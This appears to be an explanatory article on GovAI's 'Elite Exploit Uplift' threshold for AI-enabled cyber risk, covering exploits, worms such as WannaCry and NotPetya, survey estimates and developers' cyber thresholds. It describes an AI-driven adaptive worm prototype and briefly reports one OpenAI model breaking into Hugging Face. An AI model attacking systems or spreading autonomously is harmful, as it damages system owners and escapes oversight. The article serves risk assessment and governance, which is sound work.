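# Elite exploit uplift: a capability threshold for AI cyber risk, and how it is defined and tested

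## What are vulnerabilities, exploits and capability thresholds?

Elite Exploit Uplift is a proposed threshold for the hacking ability of AI models. Halstead and Righetti (2026) set it out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. Roughly, a model crosses the threshold if access to it lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write a very powerful kind of software exploit within three months. The idea relies on terms from computer security and from the safety policies that AI developers have adopted over the past few years.

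### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Programmers usually introduce vulnerabilities by accident, though people sometimes plant them on purpose. An exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to disrupt or take control of a system. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it require different skills, so a flaw can be publicly known for years without anyone managing to exploit it.

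That happened with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They became public in October 2026, and Wiz, a security company that Google owns, named the pair PHP2Shell. Every PHP version of the last decade contains at least one of the flaws, and the affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, an article that draws on WIRED and The Guardian. Researchers had identified some of the specific underlying problems in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit. Thai Duong, who runs the security firm Calif, told the Wall Street Journal that people had flagged the broader class of bug decades earlier and dismissed it as too hard to use, as Protos reported in *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*.

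In early August 2026, researchers at Calif built working exploits using both AI tools and their own expertise, under an OpenAI programme that pairs AI models with human reviewers. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model with a key role in identifying the problem. OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* (Qazinform) quoted Wiz's claim that a single researcher had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months. Wiz is a security company describing its own work, so the claim deserves some scepticism. Calif's Ryan Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

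Researchers who want a flaw fixed normally report it to the vendor in private, and both sides keep quiet until a patch (a software update that fixes the flaw) is ready. The group that knew about PHP2Shell before the announcement came to include the PHP developers, several cloud providers and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and had protections running about nine hours before the announcement. The PHP Foundation released the patch a day early, on 21 October, because the flaws' identifiers were already circulating online. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded attack attempts before then and could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws.

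A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The first official fixes covered PHP 8.2 and newer, but about 27% of PHP sites still ran PHP 7 and another 7.7% ran PHP 5. Fixes for some older versions began to appear later that day, but Protos cited an estimate that more than 800,000 internet hosts run branches too old to ever get a fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. This period is dangerous because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

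Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported tens of thousands of attempts to use PHP2Shell in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. It is much less clear how many succeeded. Amazon described the flaw as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", but the PHP Foundation said it had not yet seen any successful exploitation, and Austin thought exploitation did not yet look widespread. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied the updates. Attempts take attackers almost no effort, so their number is a poor measure of damage.

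### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, and an n-day is one the vendor has known about for n days. Exploits take the same label as the vulnerability they use. Because no patch exists for a zero-day, every machine running the software is open to attack unless another defence blocks it. Once an n-day has a published patch, the machines still exposed are those whose owners have not updated. After a few months, these may be a small share of machines or, as with PHP, still a large one.

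Under this definition, which Halstead and Righetti use, PHP2Shell stopped being a zero-day when the PHP developers first heard of it, some time before the patch came out. But *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review from Google's threat intelligence group, calls a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. By that rule, PHP2Shell would count if any of the early attempts succeeded, whatever the developers knew at the time. A reader comparing figures from different organisations has to check which definition each one uses.

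*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-days and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average, measured from first private discovery to public disclosure (Defense Daily). About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or longer, and severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones (The Intercept, 2017). Once developers had an exploitable vulnerability, they took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit.

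The number of zero-days attackers use is harder to establish because undetected ones go uncounted. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They attributed nine of the 2025 zero-days to financially motivated groups and more to spyware vendors and state espionage groups. N-days also remain useful to attackers. The same team observed that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by several espionage groups linked to China was shrinking.

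### What an exploit gives the attacker

Security researchers often classify exploits by what they achieve. One such result is remote code execution, which means running the attacker's own code on a machine without physical access to it. PHP2Shell lets an attacker do this on a web server without logging in. Attackers used zero-days for remote code execution more than for any other purpose in 2025, according to Google's count.

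What code can do on a machine depends on its privileges, the permissions that the operating system grants to a user or program. Halstead and Righetti list four levels. The lowest is the sandboxed application, a program confined to a restricted environment (a sandbox) with little access to the rest of the machine. Browsers run the code in web pages this way. Code with user privileges can do what an ordinary account holder can, such as open that person's files. Code with administrator privileges can install software and change settings for everyone. Code at the highest level, system, has the rights of the operating system itself.

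Some exploits serve only to extend access an attacker already has. A sandbox escape breaks out of a restricted environment and reaches the host system. A local privilege escalation turns limited access into administrator rights or higher, so an outsider can't use it without first getting into the machine some other way. PHP, for example, usually runs under an account with limited rights, so an attacker who got in through it would often need a second exploit to take over the whole server.

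Combining exploits in this way is called chaining, and attackers often have to do it to break into modern software. Vendors have built in exploit mitigations, which are defences, such as the sandbox, that make a vulnerability harder to exploit even while it remains unfixed. Where mitigations are strong, a single flaw may get an attacker only a little further, and the attacker needs another flaw to get past the next barrier. Charrier and colleagues found several chains in 2025 that used three or more vulnerabilities, which is part of the reason their count of zero-days in mobile devices rose from 9 to 15. Some attackers, however, used a single bug and settled for access to one application. Browsers, which vendors have hardened heavily, accounted for less than 10% of the year's zero-days. The Google team took that as a sign that the hardening works, but said attackers may simply have become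 better at hiding.

The claim that a person or an AI model "can write exploits" is harder to interpret when an attack requires a chain of them. A person or model that can write one exploit in the chain may be far from able to complete it, and the harm an attack might do depends on the access gained at the end.

### Worms and payloads

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately. Many early worms needed a victim to open an email attachment, and then mailed themselves to everyone in that person's address book. Other worms use zero-click exploits, which work without any action by the victim, such as opening a message. GovAI's strict definition also excludes exploits that require the victim to visit a web page.

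The payload is the part of the malicious code that does what the attacker ultimately wants. In ransomware it encrypts the victim's files, and in spyware it captures information and sends it back. A worm's payload is largely separate from its means of spreading, and past worms have carried very different payloads. Storm Worm recruited computers into a network that its operators used to flood other sites with traffic. Flame, which had worm-like properties, was used for espionage in the Middle East. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two 2017 attacks that GovAI's analysis relies on most, made data unusable on the machines they reached. Halstead and Righetti use the term "data-damaging worm" for this last kind, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on large numbers of systems.

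### Capability thresholds and uplift

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety policies that identify dangerous abilities and say how the developers will manage them. A capability threshold in such a policy is a level of model ability that triggers further assessment or protection. The developer describes the ability in advance, tests new models for it, and commits to a response if a model has it. The response might be safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or giving the strongest version only to vetted customers. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish and follow such frameworks, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test for systemic risks and mitigate them. Developers' policies cover only especially severe harms, and companies disagree on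 whether cyberattacks belong among them.

Many thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Uplift can enable more people to mount a serious attack, and can also let existing attackers work faster or hit more targets. A model that explains a technique only as well as a textbook provides very little uplift.

The same subtraction gives marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the new capability minus the expected harm without it. In the simple model that Halstead and Righetti use for worms, the expected damage from a class of attackers over a year is

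capability × willingness × damages,

where capability is the probability that attackers of that class could launch such a worm, willingness is the probability that at least one of them would if able, and damages is the economic cost of an attack. If the first two multiply to a 20% chance of an attack costing $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion. Suppose a new AI model raised the chance to 30%. The expected damage would be $3 billion, and the marginal risk $1 billion.

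A test score is evidence about only the first of those three terms, and the evidence is indirect. A typical test gives a model a series of tasks and counts how many it completes. A capable model may score low if testers use weak prompts or too little computing power, and a high score on practice programs may not carry over to well-defended software that millions of people use. The score of a model working alone also doesn't show what a person of middling skill could do with its help. RAND ran a study with human participants for the UK's AI Security Institute because that question was so poorly understood. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a significant gap in knowledge of how the risk is distributed among attackers, particularly those below expert level. Defenders can also use the same model to find and patch flaws before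 attackers exploit them, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the underlying problem is that too few published accounts explain how an AI ability leads to harm. Without such an account, they say, it is hard to know whether a weak test result means that a model is safe or whether a strong one means that it is too dangerous. Even with a good account, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and there is little agreement on this. California's law uses a figure of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI's framework tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

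The term "Elite Exploit Uplift" comes from a forecasting survey. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate how much AI might add to the risk from data-damaging worms. To compare the estimates, they needed everyone to imagine the same advance in AI. Small changes in wording can shift a forecast, so they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to revise the questions over two rounds of trials, and ran the survey between July 2025 and January 2026. One scenario assumed no further improvement in AI. The other assumed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to frontier models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find vulnerabilities and write "elite exploits" in three months of full-time work. They called this hypothetical finding Elite Exploit Uplift.

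An elite exploit has four features: it is zero-click, it gives remote code execution, it does so with administrator privileges or higher, and it works against more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti call the hackers TA2 actors. A TA2 actor works alone and is broadly capable in information security, and their best operation takes several weeks and up to $10,000.

In the published report, Halstead and Righetti also use Elite Exploit Uplift as a threshold for real models, and they think AI companies should test for it. Because it began as a survey scenario, the threshold is unusual in being defined by the result of a study of people rather than a benchmark score.

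## Why single out exploit development?

An attacker building a data-damaging worm needs an exploit that gets into machines, code that spreads the worm between them, and a payload that ruins the data. Halstead and Righetti based their threshold on the exploit because they think an elite exploit, which can take control of more than 10 million systems remotely and without a click from the user, is substantially harder to make than everything else combined. If they are right, a model that could supply such exploits would remove the main obstacle for people who want to release a worm but can't build one.

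Most other serious cyberattacks depend less on a single skill. The US and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its malware and exploits cost an estimated $3 million to $20 million, but the whole operation, including human spies and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Cheaper exploits would have saved very little of that. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure also tend to require many skills, so a test of exploit writing alone would measure those risks poorly.

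### The 2017 leak

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue by 2012. The exploit used flaws in an old Windows file-sharing protocol to give an attacker the highest privileges on a machine, without needing a password or a click from the user. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before a patch came out. The NSA used it for spying for at least five years. A former employee quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

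A hacking group, the Shadow Brokers, stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaws only after the theft, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April, before many users had installed the patch. On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread across the internet. It infected about 230,000 systems in roughly seven hours, until a security researcher triggered a kill switch in its code. On 27 June, Russian hackers released NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, EternalRomance.

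Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. Elite exploits suddenly became freely available, and two of the most damaging worms in history followed within eleven weeks. The dataset of major attacks they use, compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, contains no other worm since 2009.

WannaCry is the clearer of the two cases. On 9 February 2017, security researchers found a test version that could not spread. Its makers therefore had at least part of the worm three months before the attack, and EternalBlue gave it the ability to spread.

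NotPetya fits the argument less well. Russian hackers began work on it in December 2016 and may have had the NSA tools by February, before the public leak. They got into Ukrainian companies by tampering with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of the country's firms used. Inside each company's network, NotPetya spread with the two exploits and with stolen passwords, which let it reach machines that already had Microsoft's patch. Some of its spread therefore did not depend on an elite exploit, though it is unclear how much damage it would have done without EternalBlue.

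A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two, and some observers thought it was more complex than WannaCry. It carried no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. EternalRocks is further evidence that worms follow quickly once elite exploits are available. It isn't clear how many people made it or how skilled they were. If one ordinary hacker made it, that would be good evidence that the work other than exploit development is fairly easy.

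The leak may have given North Korea and Russia an ability they lacked, if they couldn't write elite exploits themselves. Or they may already have had some and preferred to save them for espionage, since an exploit loses most of its value once a worm has exposed it. Using the leaked tools sacrificed little because a patch already existed. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, though they think Russia could probably write its own exploits and North Korea probably couldn't. They point out that elite exploits were scarce either way. But under the second explanation the bottleneck is partly a matter of priorities, so AI might ease it even for states that already have the skill, by making exploits easy enough to replace that those states would use them in a worm.

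### What an elite exploit costs

NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing EternalBlue, according to three former NSA operators who spoke to the New York Times for a 2019 report that NZ Herald also carried. The Times had blamed EternalBlue for the spread of a ransomware attack on Baltimore, but Krebs on Security (2019) soon described an analysis that found no trace of the exploit in the ransomware itself. That dispute doesn't directly affect the estimate of development time, but the estimate rests on anonymous recollection.

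Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate what the year of work cost. They assume that between one and five people did it, each on a salary of $130,000 in 2012 dollars, and multiply by 1.4 for the employer's overheads. This gives $182,000 for one person, $546,000 for three and $910,000 for five. The number of people is a guess, and the calculation leaves out any failed attempts to find a suitable flaw.

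The figure may also leave out years of later work. Early versions of EternalBlue crashed so many target computers that NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, and the exploit became more stable only after a few years, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. A spy agency has to worry that a crash will alert its target. Someone writing a destructive worm might accept a less reliable exploit, so the shorter figure could still be the relevant one for that purpose.

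The other parts of a worm appear to cost less. Payloads like those in WannaCry and NotPetya now sell for about $1,000, and the rest of the software was free, so nearly all the remaining cost was skilled labour. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti assume between one person working for three months and five people working for five months, or 3 to 25 person-months. Their assumptions for EternalBlue give 12 to 60 person-months. The ranges overlap, and they say that the timeline supports their claim only weakly. Person-months also don't account for skill, and NSA analysts may have been much harder to replace than the people who wrote WannaCry.

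Market prices are better evidence that few people can do this work. Grey-market brokers, who buy exploits and resell them mostly to governments, pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit (an appendix to the GovAI report puts the top price at $9 million). Apple pays researchers $100,000 to $1 million to report a comparable exploit chain for one recent device. Spyware companies charge $100,000 to $800,000 for each phone they infect, although that price includes the spyware, and some of their exploits need the phone's user to click.

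The survey respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 TA2 actors worldwide. Halstead and Righetti argue that if many of them could write elite exploits, they would flood the market and prices would collapse. This is a strong argument that few lone hackers can write them, even if some would refuse to deal with brokers. Price is a weaker guide to what an exploit costs to make. It puts a ceiling on the cost, but the cost can be far lower. Buyers also pay less than a good exploit is worth because they can't easily check that it works before paying.

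The Shadow Brokers asked for $560 million when they auctioned their stolen hacking tools in 2016, and received bids of about $1,000. This is a weak counterexample, because they never told bidders that they had EternalBlue and would not have refunded losing bidders.

A 2016 Google contest had a similar result to the markets. The first prize was $200,000 for breaking into several Android phones knowing only their numbers and email addresses. After six months, Google had received no viable entries.

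Elite exploits have probably become harder to write since then. EternalBlue was enough by itself, whereas an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to get the same result. The highest price offered by Crowdfense, an exploit broker, rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Many experts attribute the rise to better defences, though buyers may also be paying more because a break-in is now worth more.

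### Who has written them

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, keeps a public list of those that attackers have used. For the GovAI report, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 went through 287 entries from 2020 onwards and picked out the plausible elite exploits. It found about four for 2020 to 2024 and about five for 2025 alone. Seven of the nine attacked phones or messaging apps, and most of those came from spyware companies such as NSO Group and Paragon. The other two attacked Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint server software. None came from a lone hacker of moderate skill, although a prize-winning researcher known as Orange Tsai and his team found the Exchange flaws that Chinese state hackers went on to use.

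Nobody outside the project has validated this count, and it may be too high. The report excludes the exploit behind the 2001 worm Code Red from the elite category because it reached only a few hundred thousand servers, far short of 10 million systems. Exchange and SharePoint also run on servers, but the report counts them as "mass-deployed" without showing that either would meet the same threshold. Leaving them out would reduce the count to three for 2020 to 2024 and four for 2025.

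The list also misses zero-days that nobody has caught, as any such count does, so the jump in 2025 could come from better detection as much as from more exploits. The absence of lone hackers from the list is more informative, because a criminal or vandal would probably use an elite exploit in a way that people noticed.

The history of older worms gives the argument limited support. Halstead and Righetti observe that hackers of modest skill launched many large worms before 2005 and hardly any afterwards. But they classify only 5 of the 17 worms in the Johansmeyer dataset as using an elite exploit. Most of the early ones were email worms. Of the four that damaged data, ILOVEYOU (2000) and SirCam (2001) were email worms, while WannaCry and NotPetya used elite exploits. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million systems and took an estimated two person-weeks to write.

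Email filters did much to end that period. Microsoft introduced one in 2003 and claimed a year later that it stopped more than 90% of unwanted mail. Patching also improved. After Microsoft changed the default settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5% to 90%. The decline therefore shows that lone hackers lost an easy method of attack that had never required an elite exploit. It supports the bottleneck claim only if no other easy method has appeared since. The dataset also includes only attacks that someone claimed had cost more than $800 million, and many of those claims are unreliable.

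The 2004 worm Sasser illustrates the change in difficulty. Its author was a lone hacker of low or moderate skill, and the whole worm took an estimated two person-months, even though its exploit was plausibly elite.

### The rest of the work

Anyone could download EternalBlue after April 2017, but no lone hacker or criminal group released a worm as damaging as WannaCry, though some surely wanted to. CyberScoop reported that experts expected amateurs to be stealing information with the exploit for years. This suggests that the experts thought the exploit took little skill to use, but building a destructive worm around it was apparently harder.

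However, lone hackers had little time in 2017 because patches were spreading. Halstead and Righetti think a worm would have been effective only within about three months of the leak. An attacker with a zero-day would have no published patch to race against. The lone hackers' failure is therefore better evidence of what they could do in a few weeks than of what they could do in a year.

WannaCry's faults are also some evidence against the view that the rest is easy. State hackers wrote it, yet they left in a kill switch that a researcher could trigger by registering a web address for a small fee. The payment system had no way to match a ransom to a particular computer, and the attackers' accounts received only about $250,000. Marcus Hutchins, who found the kill switch, suspects that the worm escaped before it was ready. If he is right, the errors are partly due to the worm being unfinished.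 WannaCry still did enormous damage despite them.

The survey asked respondents to estimate separately the chance that a randomly chosen attacker of each type could write an elite exploit within 12 months, and the chance that the attacker could do the rest of the job if someone else supplied the exploit. The table gives the range across the estimates from the authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster.

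| Type of attacker | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist (TA1) | 0% | 0–1% |
| Lone professional (TA2) | 0–0.5% | 0–8% |
| Ten experienced hackers (TA3) | 1–25% | 5–50% |
| Team of 100 with state support (TA4) | 27–70% | 55–100% |
| Team of 1,000 at a leading state (TA5) | 94–95% | 98–100% |

Respondents generally thought the exploit was the harder part, but did not think the rest was easy for a lone professional hacker. The median expert gave such a hacker 0% on both parts, so on that view, giving them an elite exploit would achieve nothing by itself. Only four experts answered these questions, along with 13 superforecasters. The three sets of estimates are also not fully independent, because the respondents had read a shortened draft of the report, and the report moved its own numbers towards the survey's where it judged the evidence ambiguous.

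A figure like 8% is also hard to interpret. If it is the share of individuals who could finish a worm, then 800 out of 10,000 lone professionals could do so, and one would be enough. Halstead and Righetti instead assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, so 8% is the chance that the whole class can do it. This keeps their model simple but leaves out the most capable lone hackers, who are the most likely to succeed.

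A model that is good at writing exploits would probably also help with the rest of a worm, since both depend on general coding ability. The two obstacles might therefore disappear at about the same time. But a model could improve much faster at one than at the other, and Elite Exploit Uplift measures only exploit development.

### Worms that need no elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti are more confident that elite exploits would make destructive worms easier to create than that such worms require them. Their expert reviewers suggested several ways to create these worms without elite exploits.

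An attacker could combine many weaker exploits, each for software that is less popular and less well defended. Each would be easier to find, but the attacker would need more of them and would have to make them work together in a single worm. AI might change this trade-off considerably, because a model that fell well short of writing an elite exploit could still produce many weaker ones.

A worm that needs some action from its victims could also spread widely, as ILOVEYOU did. Email is now a much less promising route, but an attacker who compromised popular websites could infect their visitors. Such a worm would probably spread more slowly, and defenders could warn people what to avoid. The sooner the warnings arrived and the more people followed them, the more they would limit the damage.

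The route that has changed most in the past year is a worm that adapts after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype. WannaCry could use only the flaws chosen before its release, so patching those flaws would stop it. The prototype uses an AI model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches, so patching any one flaw would not stop it. It runs open-weight models on the computers it has taken over and needs no human direction, according to OODA Loop's *a new ai powered computer worm*. In effect, this also removes the main drawback of combining weaker exploits, because nobody has to assemble the full set in advance.

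The researchers tested the prototype only in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American reported, and deliberately left some details out of the paper. Success there doesn't show that such a worm would get far on the open internet, where defenders can watch for unusual traffic and respond. It would presumably also need to take over enough machines that can run its model, though more capable small models would make that easier.

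A test for elite exploits would not detect any of these worms. The GovAI report leaves them out of its estimates and acknowledges that they may justify separate thresholds, which models could reach sooner. A developer that tested only for Elite Exploit Uplift could find its model well below that threshold even if the model could run an adaptive worm.

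## How do AI developers' own cyber thresholds compare?

Most large AI developers wrote their cyber thresholds before GovAI published its own. The developers' thresholds generally cover a wider range of attacks but are less specific about how to tell whether a model has crossed them.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened [well-defended] targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model reaches Critical if, with tools but "without human intervention", it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack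 on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

Neither definition mentions a human attacker. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model could make human hackers far more effective without reaching High, because High requires "automating". The two examples follow the word "including", so OpenAI could also count help to humans, but the wording doesn't require it to. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as one form of the risk.

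In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI still used both levels in November, when it rated the new GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber as High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI also seems to have kept its definition of Critical for now, since The Insider's Russian-language report on the same release, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, paraphrases it in terms very close to the 2025 text.

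Google DeepMind's threshold is much broader. A model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording was in force in January 2026, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers. The definition refers directly to marginal risk, but it doesn't specify the attacker, the kind of attack or the target's defences. Elite Exploit Uplift would count if Google judged the added harm severe enough.

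Meta's framework starts from outcomes, and as of January 2026 it listed three: the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular and well-secured software, and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces the scenarios behind these outcomes. In the zero-day scenario, the AI must find and exploit flaws that teams of human experts would need a month or more to find, on average. It must do so quickly, for much less than the black-market price, or both. This outcome is probably the closest of the three to GovAI's bar, though it doesn't require a zero-click exploit or administrator privileges.

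Anthropic is the exception, because its 2026 safety policy leaves cyber risk out, according to Halstead and Righetti. The Forum's table does list an Anthropic entry on the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Jackson and colleagues found that another Anthropic document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, has tiers of cyber risk but does not explicitly link them to thresholds. Anthropic can still hold back a model it considers dangerous. When GovAI finished its report, the company had not publicly released any version of Claude Mythos, a model with strong exploit-writing ability, that lacked strong cyber safeguards. But without a formal threshold, outsiders have less basis for judging such decisions.

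The table compares the main definitions. The Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon entries follow the texts of January 2026.

| Threshold | Who acts | What AI must make possible | How well defended the target is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Elite Exploit Uplift | A quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers, with AI | An elite exploit within three months | Not stated, but the exploit must work on more than 10 million systems |
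| OpenAI, High | Mainly the model | Automated attacks, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks, not stated for single flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model alone | Zero-day exploits of every severity, or new kinds of attack | Hardened |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not stated | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Not stated |
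| Meta, second outcome | The model | Reliable exploits for critical zero-days | Popular software that follows best practice |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, with AI | New high-value vulnerabilities and automated exploitation of them | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | No cyber threshold | | |

Amazon's definition is the closest to GovAI's in its choice of attacker, giving the example of someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. The definition closest to GovAI's in form comes from Magic, a smaller AI developer. One of Magic's criteria is that a malicious user at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". Magic sets a computing budget, which GovAI's definition does not, but GovAI gives a figure for the probability,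 while "substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%.

### Evidence and consequences

OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work such as expert testing or outside evaluations. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. An internal group of senior staff weighs the scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

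This process can move quickly. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal results and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI began tightening its controls on that basis, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. GovAI's definition requires a positive finding about people who have had three months to work. A developer that waited for such a study would respond much later than OpenAI did, so it would need a faster test to show that a model might be close to the threshold.

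The Frontier Model Forum also recommends against relying on any single test, and acknowledges that the field doesn't yet know which combination of evidence is enough. Its report suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at several difficult steps, such as finding a new zero-day exploit or writing complex malware. Developers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. These exercises give the model a clear goal that a real attacker might not have, and published solutions may be in its training data. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders. Controlled trials, in which some people use the AI and others use ordinary tools, measure uplift directly, which is the kind of evidence GovAI's bar calls for.

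Once a model reaches High, OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside release. It also requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself for large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response in August 2026, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until it could meet stricter security requirements, though some training and testing already met them. OpenAI was also responding to a break-in at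 the AI company Hugging Face by another of its models, so the pause doesn't clearly show what a Critical rating alone leads to. In November it published staged safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. They include training without internet access and a means of stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

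OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards, without changing the threshold itself, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

GovAI's threshold is not tied to a specific response. Halstead and Righetti suggest only that companies consider mitigations if a model crosses it, and the experts they surveyed disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

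### How one model could cross some lines and not others

Suppose a new model is very good at helping a person write exploits. It can explain why an attempt failed and suggest what to try next, but it loses track of the work when left alone for more than a day. Researchers give it to 100 moderately skilled hackers, and 30 of them produce an elite exploit within three months. No one in a comparison group without the model succeeds.

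This model crosses GovAI's threshold. It doesn't reach OpenAI's Critical level because it needs human intervention, and whether it reaches High depends on whether OpenAI counts removing a bottleneck for humans. It doesn't produce Meta's zero-day outcome, which requires automation. Amazon would have to decide whether the help amounted to automated exploitation, and Google DeepMind would need an estimate of the extra harm.

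Conversely, a model that could work alone for weeks but exploited only specialised business software might reach High while helping very few hackers to write an elite exploit. The thresholds therefore don't form a single scale with GovAI's between High and Critical.

### How much harm counts as severe

Halstead and Righetti contrast the $1 billion damage threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with the $100 billion threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI itself defines severe harm as "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", or thousands of people killed or gravely injured. xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

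Whether the worst cyberattacks so far would meet the threshold depends on which of these figures is used. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. NotPetya would be far above California's figure and far below OpenAI's. Worst-case versions of the two worms might have cost around $100 billion, which would still only approach the level OpenAI calls severe.

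OpenAI could still act on a model that made another NotPetya likely. The company uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, and it tracks cyber because it considers some cyberattacks on that scale plausible. It then rates each model by what the model can do, without having to estimate the cost of any particular attack. The safeguards that follow from a High rating should also reduce the risk of smaller attacks.

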